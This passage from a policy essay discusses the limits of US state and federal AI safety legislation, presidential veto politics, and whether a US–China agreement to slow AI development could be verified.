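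The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws evidently didn't think those laws were enough. In their September appeal, published by the New York State Assembly, they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe.

A federal law would reach further, but its main obstacle is political. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but would have to get them past a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies' public agreement had not been enough to produce a law, though one would have been possible without it.

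A US law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whether or not they had signed anything in Paris, but it could not bind developers in China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he says much less about an international deal. If Lifland is right, the United States and China would have to reach an agreement that neither could enforce in court, so each would need its own way to check that the other was complying.
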